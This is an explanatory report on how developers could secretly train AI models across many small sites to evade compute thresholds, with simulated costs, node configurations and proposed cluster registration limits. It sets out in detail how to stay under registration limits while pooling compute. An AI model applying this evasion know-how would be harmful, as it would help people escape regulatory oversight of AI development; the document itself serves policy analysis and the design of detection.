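# Detecting and preventing illicit distributed AI training: cluster thresholds, chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing

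## What illicit distributed training is and why small sites matter

Distributed training means training one AI model on hardware at several separate sites, linked by ordinary or dedicated networks. It is illicit when it breaks a rule, for instance when a developer secretly trains a model above a legal size limit. Most existing and proposed rules on large AI models assume that a large training run needs a large computing site that officials can find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines what happens to those rules if a developer spreads the run over many small sites instead. The study, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, is based on a simulation and documents no real case.

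### Compute, clusters and visibility

The size of a language model's training run is measured by the number of simple arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it takes. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP, according to an estimate that Rahman cites. Training runs on clusters, which are groups of AI chips wired together so that they can share one task. A training threshold is the amount of FLOP above which a rule applies to a model, and a cluster threshold is the amount of hardware in one place above which the owner must register it.

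Nvidia's H100, the chip that policy papers use as their unit of measurement, performs at most 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. A site with 32 of them would need ten years at that rate to reach 10^25 FLOP, and longer in practice, since no site runs at its rated maximum. One such site is therefore little threat to a rule on large models. Forty of them running at the same rate could finish in three months if they lost no efficiency by working apart, so the threat from small sites depends heavily on how much they lose.

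Regulators like compute as a target because it is detectable, excludable (a government can restrict who gets the chips) and quantifiable (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Detection works well at the frontier. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), the largest runs draw well above 100 megawatts, as much as around 80,000 households use. Rahman believes nobody can hide a site that large. It appears in grid data and satellite images, and its waste heat shows up in infrared.

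Small sites give off much weaker signals. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an openly released language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or the consumption of about 120 households by the same ratio, and a site with a few dozen chips would use less. Power readings also cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would cause false alarms. Because heat and electricity readings are of little use for small sites, Rahman expects a regulator to rely on network monitoring and in-person inspections. Even if the regulator found a node (one self-contained site within a distributed run), it might be unable to prove that the node was part of a larger run.

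### How sites train together over slow links

Developers build big sites mainly because ordinary training needs very fast connections. A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters. At each training step, the chips process a batch of text and work out how every parameter should change to reduce the model's errors. When many copies of the model share the work, they average these proposed changes, called gradients, after every step to keep the copies identical. Inside a data centre, a step takes less than a second. Over a home connection of a few hundred megabits per second, chips training a model with billions of parameters would spend nearly all their time waiting. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Agora* that each exchange of gradients would take tens of minutes.

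Workers can get round this by exchanging results less often. In *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, Stich (2018) analysed a version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard step-by-step training method, in which each worker trains alone and the workers average their results only occasionally. Stich proved that the number of exchanges can fall by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps without reducing the rate of learning, so a run of 10,000 steps could need only a hundredth as many exchanges. The proof covers convex problems, which are mathematically well-behaved. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, so the evidence for large models comes from experiments.

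The main line of those experiments began at Google DeepMind with Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, short for "distributed low-communication" training. It works like this:

1. Every site receives the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps, where H is typically in the hundreds.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from those it started with. The difference sums up what the site's copy learned in that round.
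4. The sites pool and average these differences, and a second, "outer" optimiser uses the average to update the shared model. With k sites, starting parameters θ and site results θᵢ, the average is Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ).
5. The updated model goes back to every site and the next round begins.

The outer optimiser carries some of the direction of earlier rounds into the next, which worked much better than plain averaging. In the main test, eight workers trained a model of 150 million parameters and exchanged results every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same time and compute. Ordinary training for eight times as many steps used the same compute and reached 14.72, but took eight times as long. Exchanging every 1,000 steps rather than every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. The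 largest model in the study had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Later versions removed practical obstacles. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends the model in fragments while training continues, which lowers the peak load on the network. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which sites don't have to wait for one another. A central synchroniser merges whatever updates have arrived, and late sites catch up afterwards. The system matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and in a smaller test it mixed two types of Google chip in one run.

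Sites can also send less data in each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run over ordinary internet links in which each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Participants trained for 30 steps at a time, then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model, each rounded to two bits. They kept what they hadn't sent and added most of it to the next round, so little was lost. Each message was more than 146 times smaller than a full one. Combined with the 30-step interval, this cut traffic roughly 4,400-fold compared with a full exchange at every step.

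The finished model has 72 billion parameters. It scored higher than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an older model trained in a conventional data centre, on two of seven standard tests and lower on the other five. It was trained on little more than half as much text. Lidin and colleagues accept that the comparison is loose, because the two models learned from different data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, lists no larger run of this kind and notes that Covenant-72B's efficiency relative to a single data centre remains unspecified. Rahman puts the run at 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU's training threshold, so claims about much bigger runs across small sites are extrapolations.

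### One developer or many volunteers

Covenant-72B was a volunteer effort that anyone with suitable hardware could join, unlike a company training across its own scattered sites. Kryś and colleagues propose calling training *distributed* when one central entity coordinates the work across physically distant pools of compute, and *decentralised* when a community supplies the compute and no central entity coordinates it. Writers still use the terms loosely. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay that seems to date from late 2024, uses "decentralized" for a single company training across several data centres.

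Developers use the same distributed training techniques for different reasons. Large companies spread their runs because no single location can supply enough electricity. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. Decentralised projects want models that no large company controls. The Agora project trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days on 330 contributed nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Avraham and colleagues measured its efficiency at 63% of that of a conventional H100 cluster, and no contributor held the complete model.

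For a regulator, distributed and decentralised training differ in who can be held responsible. A distributed run has a developer with legal obligations, while a fully decentralised one might not, although Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no project was yet fully decentralised. They are more concerned about compute structuring, which means splitting a training run into parts that each stay below a reporting threshold. The Hyperdimensional essay had already observed that evaders can use a per-facility threshold to work out exactly how finely to divide the work. Its author doubted that the split would work across different types of hardware, but the mixed-chip test of 2026 gives less reason for doubt, at least for small models.

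### When distributed training breaks a rule

Spreading a run over many sites is lawful in itself. A run is illicit when the developer breaks a rule, and the rules differ considerably in what they require. The table draws on Rahman's list of thresholds, Scher and colleagues' treaty text (discussed below) and, for the state laws, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a trade-press report.

| Instrument | Applies to | What it demands | Status, December 2026 |
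|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Safety evaluations, risk mitigation, reports of serious incidents | In force |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Registration of the developer, published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
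| US Executive Order 14110 | Runs above 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for mainly biological sequence data) | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| Proposed international agreement | Training above 10^24 FLOP; further training of existing models above 10^23 | Prohibition, with approval and monitoring of training from 10^22 | Proposal only |

None of the laws in the table forbids training a model, whatever its size. A company could lawfully train a 10^26 FLOP model across hundreds of sites in California, provided it published its safety framework and reported incidents as SB 53 requires. The offence would be skipping those duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California and New York laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to Ansari, the EU and US rules share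 a weakness because regulators rely on developers' self-reported compute figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

No US or EU law in force in December 2026 appears to require owners to register a cluster because of its computing power. New York's registration requirement applies to companies, not clusters. Executive Order 14110 used to require reports on clusters, but only those above 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Federal rules on frontier models and data centres were still bills in November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). One of the bills, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint each year. A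 site with a few dozen chips is far below that threshold.

Export controls, by contrast, apply to the chips, regardless of the size of the training run. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces them, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Anyone who trains on smuggled chips benefits from a breach of those controls, even if the model is small. Ansari notes that the controls themselves give BIS no way to verify where a chip is or who uses it after the sale. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) record in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Congress was pressing for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill.

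The outright ban in the last row of the table comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute as Rahman, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A similar idea appeared earlier in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The 2025 agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP is low, about a fifth of what it took to train OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B. To keep anyone from secretly exceeding the limit, the agreement would also require monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

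By late 2026, Crowell & Moring saw bipartisan support emerging in Congress for measures ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence. One incoming member had called for a pause on AI development. A developer who secretly carried on during a pause would gain an advantage over those who complied, so advocates of a pause have to explain how a regulator would catch one.

### Three kinds of evader

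An evader is anyone who trains AI in breach of a rule and tries to stay undetected. Ansari distinguishes commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and nation states. They differ in their aims and in how far a regulator can reach them.

A court can reach a company's staff, investors, bank accounts and customers. If the company sells the model, someone may ask where it came from. Rahman thinks the extra expense of distributed training (about three times the cost of a single site for a 10^25 FLOP run) makes it unattractive to companies today, but that some might pay it if regulation became the bottleneck.

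A private network is a group that pools chips or money with no public business behind it. Its members resemble the volunteers of Covenant-72B but hide what they are doing. The network would fall outside New York's definition of a large frontier developer because it has no revenue, and it may never offer a product that draws scrutiny. Its weak points are money and the number of people who have to keep quiet.

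A state can pay for the hardware and protect its own staff from prosecution. No domestic regulator oversees it, so another government or a treaty body must detect the training, working largely from outside the state's borders. Scher and colleagues plan for this case. They assume little trust between Washington and Beijing, and their agreement lets each use its own satellites and intelligence services to check on the other.

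## How large a hidden training run could be and what it would cost

An evader who splits a training run over small sites wastes compute. Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much is wasted and how much hardware the evader would have to buy as a result. The simulated evader is a well-funded developer whose nodes are each no faster than 16 H100s, so none would have to be registered under the proposed international agreement. The nodes exchange data over ordinary broadband at 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre. For any amount of compute, the simulator finds the cheapest hardware that could deliver it in about two years.

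### How much compute a distributed run loses

Rahman starts from throughput, the total number of operations that go into training. The standard estimate is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Two discounts follow:

- local-equivalent compute = throughput × η
- quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

Local-equivalent compute is the compute left after the losses from spreading the run across sites. Quality-adjusted compute is the compute a well-designed run at a single site would need to produce an equally good model. Both η and χ lie between 0 and 1, and η is the product of three or four factors.

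Part of the loss comes from the synchronisation interval, because copies of the model drift further apart the longer they train alone. Rahman sets the resulting efficiency factor at 1 − α log₁₀(H), where H is the number of steps between exchanges and α falls as models grow. For a model of 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so exchanging every 50 steps wastes about 9% of the compute. Compressing the exchanged data wastes even less. Rahman puts the loss at 1% for 150-fold compression, because the Covenant-72B training run used almost that much compression with little apparent harm.

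Divergence between the copies usually harms training the most. Each copy trains on different text and reaches a different solution, and the average of several good solutions can be a poor one. The factor for divergence ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 in the runs that Rahman models.

Activation compression matters only when a model is too large for one node's memory. Several nodes can then each hold part of the model and pass intermediate results, called activations, to one another during every step, which is known as pipeline parallelism. The activations need compression to fit through a slow connection, and the compression errors build up from node to node. On Rahman's cautious assumptions, a chain of eight nodes keeps only 56% of its compute.

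Overall η is the product of the synchronisation, compression and divergence factors. Rahman's cheapest way to match the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, trains a 250-billion-parameter model on 625 nodes, with 19 steps between exchanges. The synchronisation factor is 1 − 0.05 × 1.28 = 0.94, and the compression factor is 0.99. Since η is only 0.15, the divergence factor must be about 0.16.

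The estimate of divergence therefore matters more than any other part of η. Rahman takes it mainly from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). Charles and colleagues trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters as one, two, four or eight copies that exchanged results every 30 steps. With eight copies, the prediction error was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model but only 1.1% higher for the largest. Two copies did slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters. They then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, which confirmed their predictions. Larger models seem to suffer less from divergence, which helps an evader.

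Small differences in error can still represent a lot of compute. Using the same data, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) equates going from one node to eight with a 1.5-fold loss of training compute. Naively extending that trend gives about a 3.5-fold loss at 625 nodes and a sixfold loss at 10,000. Rahman's η of 0.15 for 625 nodes is a loss of more than sixfold, so the simulator predicts a considerably larger penalty for the evader than Epoch's trend does. Nobody has published a run with anywhere near that many copies of a large model, so it is unclear which estimate is closer.

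The second discount, χ, accounts for overtraining. A given amount of compute is best used by balancing the size of a model against the amount of text it learns from. Researchers call this balance Chinchilla-optimal, after a 2022 model, and Charles and colleagues take it to be 20 tokens per parameter. An evader often can't keep to it because a small node has too little memory for a large model. Sixteen of Nvidia's GH200 chips, for example, can hold a model of about 160 billion parameters. Any further compute has to go into training the same model on more text, and each extra token helps less than the last.

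Rahman thinks χ is too pessimistic when overtraining is modest. Commercial developers overtrain on purpose, since a smaller model costs less to run. This argument is stronger for a model trained on two or three times the optimal amount of text than for one trained on 50 times that amount.

### Where the two-year limit comes from

A developer gains nothing from training for ever. Chips get cheaper, training methods improve and budgets grow, so a run that starts later can overtake one that has been going for years. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

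T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three rates are the yearly logarithmic growth of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending on AI. To see why the rule works, suppose the finishing date is fixed and the rates sum to g. A run that starts T years before that date gets T years of computing, but with resources only e^(−gT) times as good as those available at the finish. Its total effective computing is therefore proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g.

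Hardware currently improves 1.37-fold a year and software threefold, while spending grows 3.5-fold. The natural logarithms of these rates add up to 2.67, so the limit is 1/2.67 years, or about four and a half months. Rahman instead assumes annual growth of 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, after corresponding with Scher and colleagues about how their agreement would slow the field. Those logarithms add up to 0.493, which raises the limit to 1/0.493 years, or about 740 days.

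The choice of 740 days thus assumes that a strict international agreement has already slowed AI down. Rahman uses the same 740 days to estimate the cost of breaching the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, which exist without any such agreement. An evader could train a model for two years today, but competitors would have overtaken it long before it was finished.

### What the hardware would cost

Rahman's cheapest configurations for seven targets of local-equivalent compute are as follows. The costs cover hardware but not buildings, electricity or staff.

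| Target (FLOP) | Nodes | η | χ | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (limit in the proposed agreement) | 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3×10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 3.3×10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 3.3×10^24 | $6.3 million |
| 10^25 (EU AI Act) | 34 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.4×10^24 | $31 million |
| 2.1×10^25 (GPT-4) | 101 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.8×10^24 | $91 million |
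| 3.8×10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.2×10^25 | $441 million |
| 6.6×10^25 (GPT-5) | 2,880 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 1.9×10^25 | $2.3 billion |
| 10^26 (California SB 53) | 4,706 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 2.1×10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The 10^25 run shows how the numbers fit together:

1. Each of the 34 nodes has 16 GH200 chips, which makes 544 chips. At 8-bit precision they can perform at most 1.08×10^18 operations per second.
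2. Over 740 days that comes to 6.9×10^25 operations.
3. A utilisation of about 40% of that maximum reproduces Rahman's result and leaves a throughput of 2.7×10^25.
4. Multiplying by an η of 0.37 gives 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute.
5. Multiplying by a χ of 0.63 gives a quality-adjusted 6.4×10^24.

The chips cost $28,000 each, or $15.2 million in total. Rahman multiplies this total by 1.64 to include the servers and by 1.23 to include the rest of the cluster, which gives $30.7 million, about three times the cost of a single site.

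A utilisation of 40% also reproduces the other rows up to Llama 3.1-405B, but for the two largest runs it gives about 15 times more compute than Rahman reports. In those runs, each copy of the model spans two nodes, and the copies exchange results every three steps. These frequent exchanges keep the copies from diverging, which explains why η recovers to about 0.4. However, they probably also leave the chips idle most of the time while data crosses the network. If so, the $3.8 billion figure is much more sensitive to connection speed than the $31 million figure.

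The quality-adjusted compute figures are less alarming than the targets. Going from the 10^25 run to the 10^26 run multiplies the cost by more than 120 but the quality-adjusted compute by only 3.3. For $3.8 billion, the evader gets the equivalent of a well-designed single-site run of 2.1×10^25 FLOP, about what GPT-4 took. The model would be better than GPT-4 because training methods have improved since, but everyone else can use those methods too. Even the largest run is equivalent to less than a third of the estimated compute of GPT-5, a 2025 model, so the quality-adjusted figures don't support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training could produce models as capable as the current frontier.

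A hidden network could cross a regulatory compute threshold more easily than it could train a frontier model. If a regulator counts all operations performed, including wasted ones, the 34-node network passes 10^25 FLOP after about nine months. Its developer would then have legal duties under the EU AI Act, even though ordinary training could produce an equally good model with much less than 10^25 FLOP.

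The largest runs also need an implausible amount of text. By the 6 × N × D formula, the 10^25 run would use about 28 trillion tokens, roughly twice the 14.8 trillion that Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek-V3. The 10^26 run would use about 235 trillion. Rahman assumes that the evader never has to repeat text and admits that this is generous, because developers have not yet assembled that much text from the open web. Repeating text would reduce quality further, a loss that χ doesn't include.

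Chips are plentiful by comparison. Epoch counted computing power equal to about 15.7 million H100s worldwide at the end of 2025. The 34-node network would use about 0.003% of that, and the 10^26 run about 0.5%. A regulator could much more easily overlook the smaller purchase.

### If the evader has only six months

Rahman recognises that whistleblowers, inspections and financial investigations are more likely to expose a two-year run than a shorter one, which would push evaders towards shorter runs. But a shorter run needs more hardware to reach the same compute, and therefore more sites and more money. Rahman expects that some evaders, including those with the most capable models, would still train for as long as the formula allows.

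For those who don't, Rahman writes that six months would still be enough to exceed the relevant thresholds "by wide margins". By the table's figures, this isn't true of networks that need the full two years to reach their targets. Six months is a quarter of 740 days, so the 34 nodes would deliver about 2.5×10^24 FLOP of local-equivalent compute instead of 10^25. They would perform 6.7×10^24 operations, which is also below the EU threshold. The two-node and 4,706-node networks would miss their own targets too. Quality would fall by less than three-quarters, because a shorter run overtrains the model less.

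Buying four times as many nodes wouldn't fully make up for the lost time, because η falls as the number of copies grows. The 101-node network would reach about 5.2×10^24 in six months, half the EU threshold at three times the cost. It would exceed the threshold only if the count were of operations performed. Rahman's statement does hold for the proposed agreement's limit of 10^24. The seven-node network would almost reach that limit in six months, so an evader could pass it with somewhat more than $6.3 million of hardware, which a small company could afford.

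Long runs also need many repairs. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At the same rate, the 544 chips of the 34-node network would have about 190 failures in 740 days, or one every four days. Rahman assumes in the model that every node finishes its work at the same moment, but expects known techniques for handling late or broken nodes to keep their effect small.

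### How far real runs support the model

Covenant-72B, a model of 72 billion parameters, is the best test so far, and slow connections didn't stop it from training. Nodes were limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so their chips were at work 94.5% of the time. (This is not comparable with the 40% above, which measures how close working chips come to their maximum speed.) In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a model of 10 billion parameters, chips were at work 82% of the time because each exchange took more than eight minutes.

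On average, 17 participants contributed to each round, out of about 24 who submitted work. The organisers capped contributors at 20. Each participant was expected to have at least eight B200 chips, which equal about 18 H100s at the speed Rahman lists for the GB200 version. That is slightly more than the 16 H100s that the proposed agreement would allow without registration. So the leading real example used somewhat larger nodes than the simulated evader, and far fewer of them than in most rows of the table.

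The run needed active management. When fewer participants joined than expected, Lidin and colleagues extended the training schedule. Late in training, the model improved more slowly than expected, so they reduced the size of the shared updates by about a third. Evaders attempting a much larger run would probably face problems of their own, which they couldn't discuss in public.

Rahman's model may overstate the compute lost at this scale. Its η values of 0.60 for seven nodes and 0.37 for 34 suggest that a 17-node run should lose about half its compute. But Covenant-72B scored higher on three of seven tests and lower on four than K2, a 65-billion-parameter model that LLM360 trained in an ordinary cluster with slightly more compute. One would expect a run that had lost half its compute to do worse. The two models were trained on different text, though, so the comparison can't measure the loss.

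Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* tests reliability rather than scale. The researchers split training among eight groups of chips and simulated the failures expected with 1.2 million chips. The system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for the best conventional method, and the resulting models were about equally good. The actual experiments ran on thousands of chips. The largest run described in detail trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which took about 3×10^22 FLOP by the 6 × N × D formula, or a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's total.

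The same experiments show that tolerance for slow nodes needs careful design. In the test with two types of chip, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 when the central synchroniser merged updates as soon as a single group had reported. Letting it wait briefly for other groups restored the score to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, 20 to 50 times the speed that Rahman assumes for the evader.

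Rahman fitted the key factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies. The table applies them to models 10 to 300 times as large and to up to 250 times as many copies. This extrapolation matters less for the 10^25 run, which has about twice as many copies as Covenant-72B and a model about twice as large, although it would take more than 50 times the compute. The 10^26 run has thousands of copies, and nothing comparable exists. Its result also depends heavily on the losses from compressing activations. Replacing Rahman's best guesses with cautious values cuts the quality-adjusted compute of an eight-stage pipeline at 2,000 nodes by 49%.

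The Chinchilla relationship was fitted to runs of up to 6×10^23 FLOP, so χ could be too high or too low for larger ones. There is reasonably good evidence that an evader could exceed 10^24 FLOP. Exceeding 10^25 is plausible, but the claim that an evader could reach 10^26 is little more than a rough guess.

### Whether anyone could assemble a frontier-scale run

In a 2025 analysis of open networks, in which volunteers and small companies pool their chips to train models, Epoch AI also expected that slow connections wouldn't stop the networks from catching up with frontier training runs. The compute used in the networks' largest runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but was still about a thousandth of that used for the largest models. If both trends held, the networks would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch didn't expect them to catch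 up this decade, however, because it doubted that they could gather enough chips.

To estimate how much computing power decentralized networks might gather, Epoch looked at earlier projects. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4×10^18 operations per second at its peak. A network that fast could complete a training run of about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin mining hardware is worth around $30 billion, and the same amount spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3×10^27 FLOP. On this basis, Epoch thought that networks might grow 30- to 3,000-fold and that their fast growth could last three to six years. Covenant-72B appeared three months later and fell within the range Epoch had given for existing runs, 6×10^22 to 6×10^23 FLOP, so it is too early to say whether the trend is holding.

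The forecast applies only loosely to an evader. Open networks have to attract contributors, while a company or state can simply buy chips. But an evader can't advertise for help the way an open network can.

Other researchers think the danger to regulation is overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, published before Covenant-72B, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier training, even if the training is spread across many buildings. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of compute. The article adds that secret sites would need huge amounts of fibre-optic cable, which would be easy to notice during construction. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch, considered it almost impossible to train a frontier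 model on a network of ordinary computers.

Covenant-72B's participants used commodity internet links, which has weakened the argument about cables, at least for models of its size. The argument about ownership is still strong for the most expensive runs, because few organisations could spend $3.8 billion on chips, and fewer could do it unnoticed. Many more than a dozen could spend $31 million.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more pessimistic in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, and that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Each group would be about nine times the size of Rahman's entire 34-node network, so their warning doesn't depend on tiny sites working well together.

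Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions. Heim and Pilz consider a market in which large training runs are legal and companies prefer big, efficient sites. Scher and Thiergart assume an international ban and a state determined to break it. In their scenario, nobody would openly build a large site for forbidden training, so the state would accept the inefficiency of small ones.

Changes in training methods could also make the existing estimates too low. Rahman models only pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of text, because it requires the most communication. Developers increasingly follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Separate machines can produce those attempts with little communication between them. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run, drew on more than 800 nodes in this way,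 and the machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. Transformer suggests that distributed training is easy to monitor because it needs large sites and heavy cabling, and that a shift towards reinforcement learning could remove that need. Erdil cautioned, however, that researchers did not yet understand the new methods well.

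## Setting the size at which a cluster must be registered

A regulator can't visit every building that contains computers, so the rules have to state how much hardware an owner may keep in one place without registering it. A high limit lets evaders do a lot of training on unregistered clusters, while a low one forces universities and small companies to register and gives officials more sites than they can check. The limits in the two main proposals so far differ by a factor of more than 6,000.

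### Two limits with different purposes

Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, applied only to machines connected by fast links. The order set the minimum link speed at 100 gigabits per second, and the rule BIS proposed in September 2024 to carry out the order would have raised it to 300 (Mayer Brown, 2024). The proposed rule would have required owners to report the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster every quarter, including anything planned for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). An owner who dropped below the threshold would have had to keep filing until seven reports had shown no changes.

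BIS wanted to know how many American companies had the hardware to develop powerful models, not to catch evaders. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government survey industries that the military depends on. The limit would have been a weak way to find hidden training, even at a single site. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at 40% of its maximum speed, would reach the order's other reporting level of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A cluster a quarter as large would need about four months and would never appear in the cluster reports, although its owner would still have to report the training run.

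Scher and colleagues set their limit at 16 H100-equivalents (an H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100) to restrict what a single unregistered site could do. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the proposed agreement begins to monitor training, and two years to reach 10^24, which it prohibits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely own that many. The limit also reflects the difficulty of finding small sites. Scher and colleagues think that officials could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

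The two-year figure assumes that the site works alone. In Rahman's simulation, two such sites working together pass 10^24 FLOP within the same two years, for $1.6 million.

Scher and colleagues had tried to prevent this by defining chips as one cluster if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits per second. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a post from Rahman's institute, MIRI, explains that they chose this speed because it is slower than the links between AI chips in a data centre but faster than almost any home internet connection. The definition also covers chips "networked to perform workloads together", whatever the speed of the link. A hidden distributed run would therefore already have broken the agreement, but this would have been hard to prove because the owner of one small site could deny any connection to the others.

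A well-chosen size limit makes violations easier to prove, because an owner who fails to register a site above the limit has broken the rule regardless of what its chips were computing.

### Why a speed limit isn't enough

A limit on speed doesn't control how large a model a site can train, because that depends on memory. Rahman gives the example of the A100, an older Nvidia chip that is about a third as fast as the H100 but has just as much memory in its 80 GB version. Fifty A100s are as fast as 15.8 H100s, so they fall below the limit, but they have 4,000 GB of memory, compared with 1,280 GB for 16 H100s. The A100 chips also cost slightly less, at $350,000 compared with $400,000 for the H100s.

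During training, a chip must store each parameter, its gradient and the optimiser's running records on it. This takes 14 to 17 GB per billion parameters in Rahman's configurations. Sixteen H100s can therefore train a model of about 91 billion parameters, and 50 A100s can train one of about 240 billion. The larger model suits an evader better because overtraining and divergence affect it less.

Rahman proposes a second limit of 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An owner would have to register a cluster that exceeded either limit. Scher and colleagues have since added the memory limit to the text of their agreement. The table, calculated from Rahman's chip specifications, shows the largest cluster an owner could keep unregistered under each version of the rule.

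| Chip | Most chips under the speed limit | Memory they hold (GB) | Most chips under both limits | Speed of those chips (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 1,280 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 4,000 | 16 | 5.0 |
| Nvidia GH200 | 16 | 2,304 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 7 | 1,344 | 6 | 13.7 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 49 | 3,136 | 20 | 6.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 26 | 3,328 | 10 | 6.1 |
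| Google TPU v5p | 34 | 3,230 | 13 | 6.0 |
| Google TPU v6e | 17 | 544 | 17 | 15.8 |

The memory limit cuts the permitted speed of an A100 node by more than two-thirds. It also has a large effect on Huawei's chips, which matters if the evader is in China. It makes no difference to nodes of H100s or of Google's TPU v6e.

### What the memory limit would do to an evader

By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model of 91 billion parameters should be trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D formula then gives 10^24 FLOP, which is also the agreement's ceiling. A node within the memory limit can train efficiently up to the ceiling but not far beyond it. To exceed the ceiling, the evader must overtrain a small model or split a larger one across several nodes, and both waste compute.

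Rahman estimates that the evader would need about five times as many nodes to produce an equally good model, and that a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about 50% more, or about $46 million instead of $31 million. In a post published a month before Rahman's full paper, MIRI claims that the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. Rahman's estimate is more cautious and applies to a particular amount of compute.

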